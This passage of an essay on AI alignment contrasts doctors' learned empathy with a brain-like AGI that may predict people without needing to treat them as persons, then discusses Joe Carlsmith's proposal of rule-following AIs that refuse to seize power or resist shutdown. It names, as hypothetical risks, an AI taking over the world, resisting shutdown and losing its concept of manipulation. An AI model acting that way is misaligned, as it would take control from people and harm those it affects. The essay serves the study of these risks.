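Medical students learn physiology as adults, after about two decades of living with other people. A brain-like AGI could learn about molecules before it had met anyone. Its programmers could introduce it to people first, but they would find it harder to reproduce the rest of a human childhood. Byrnes warns that human social instincts have always developed in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and may not produce the same behaviour under other conditions.

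Doctors also have bodies like their patients', so a doctor who has been sick knows what nausea is like. Byrnes considers giving an AGI emotions of its own, but he leans towards letting it form concepts of people's emotions by watching them. Programmers would then find those concepts and label them for the reward function. Such an agent might recognise nausea reliably without having felt anything like it. Doctors also have colleagues who can be shocked by what they do, and patients who can complain. A superhuman agent might have no equals, or only copies of itself.

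The most important difference is that doctors never predict patients from physics. A cardiologist may know what a drug will do to a man's heart, but to predict whether he will take it, she has to consider what he believes and fears. She cannot do her job without thinking of him as a person, so premise 2 is false of her. The evidence from medical schools therefore suggests that people can learn a great deal about mechanisms and still care about one another as long as they still need to understand one another's reasons, but it does not show what would happen if they no longer needed to.

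Where the comparison with doctors holds, it is not entirely comforting. Doctors also find other people's suffering unpleasant, and some learn to shut it out even though their patients can ask them to listen.

### Safety without human-like care

Today's language models are a different kind of precedent because they learned from human writing. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus already reasons about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions from that writing and its later training. The commenter would rather have a being with its morality rule the world than a randomly chosen human. Byrnes replied that the language models of the time were basically fine, mainly because they imitated people, but that he expected later systems to rely less on imitation and a brain-like AGI not to use it at all.

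If he is right, researchers can learn little about brain-like AGI from experiments on language models. They could give a model the friend's description of the woman in the kitchen, then the neurologist's, and compare its advice. Colder advice after the neurologist's description might reflect how coldly people tend to write about brain regions, and it would not show what happens when an agent whose sympathy depends on a trigger no longer needs to think about people.

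The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether a safe AI needs human-like motives. In an essay from a series on how to solve the alignment problem, he grants that AIs may turn out to have strange, inhuman drives. This would be disastrous if people built an AI to shape the whole future by its own values, since those values would have to be exactly right. He thinks even an AI with perfect values would probably have reason to take over the world. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown.

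Carlsmith compares these refusals to a moral rule against lying. Someone who follows the rule considers whether what he is about to say is a lie, not how to minimise the number of lies in the world. He might refuse to tell one lie now even if he expected to tell five later as a result. An AI could follow such rules for reasons no human would recognise, as long as it behaved safely in the situations it met. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no human would make.

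If this is right, the woman's safety does not depend on an agent continuing to see her as a person. The agent could be trustworthy towards her without sympathy, as a legislator can protect her without feeling anything. But Carlsmith admits that an AI pursuing a long-term goal may find harmful routes that its rules do not cover, and that strange motives make it harder to predict how the rules will apply in a new case. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power over people, and is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability.

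The rules would also need concepts such as deception. Byrnes worries that a very good predictor would no longer have a firm concept of manipulation, and this worry applies to those concepts as much as to sympathy. Carlsmith can reply that the concepts need only work well enough in practice. His proposal still gives up part of what people want from care. An agent that followed his rules would bring the woman supper if told to, but it would have no reason of its own to notice that she hadn't eaten.
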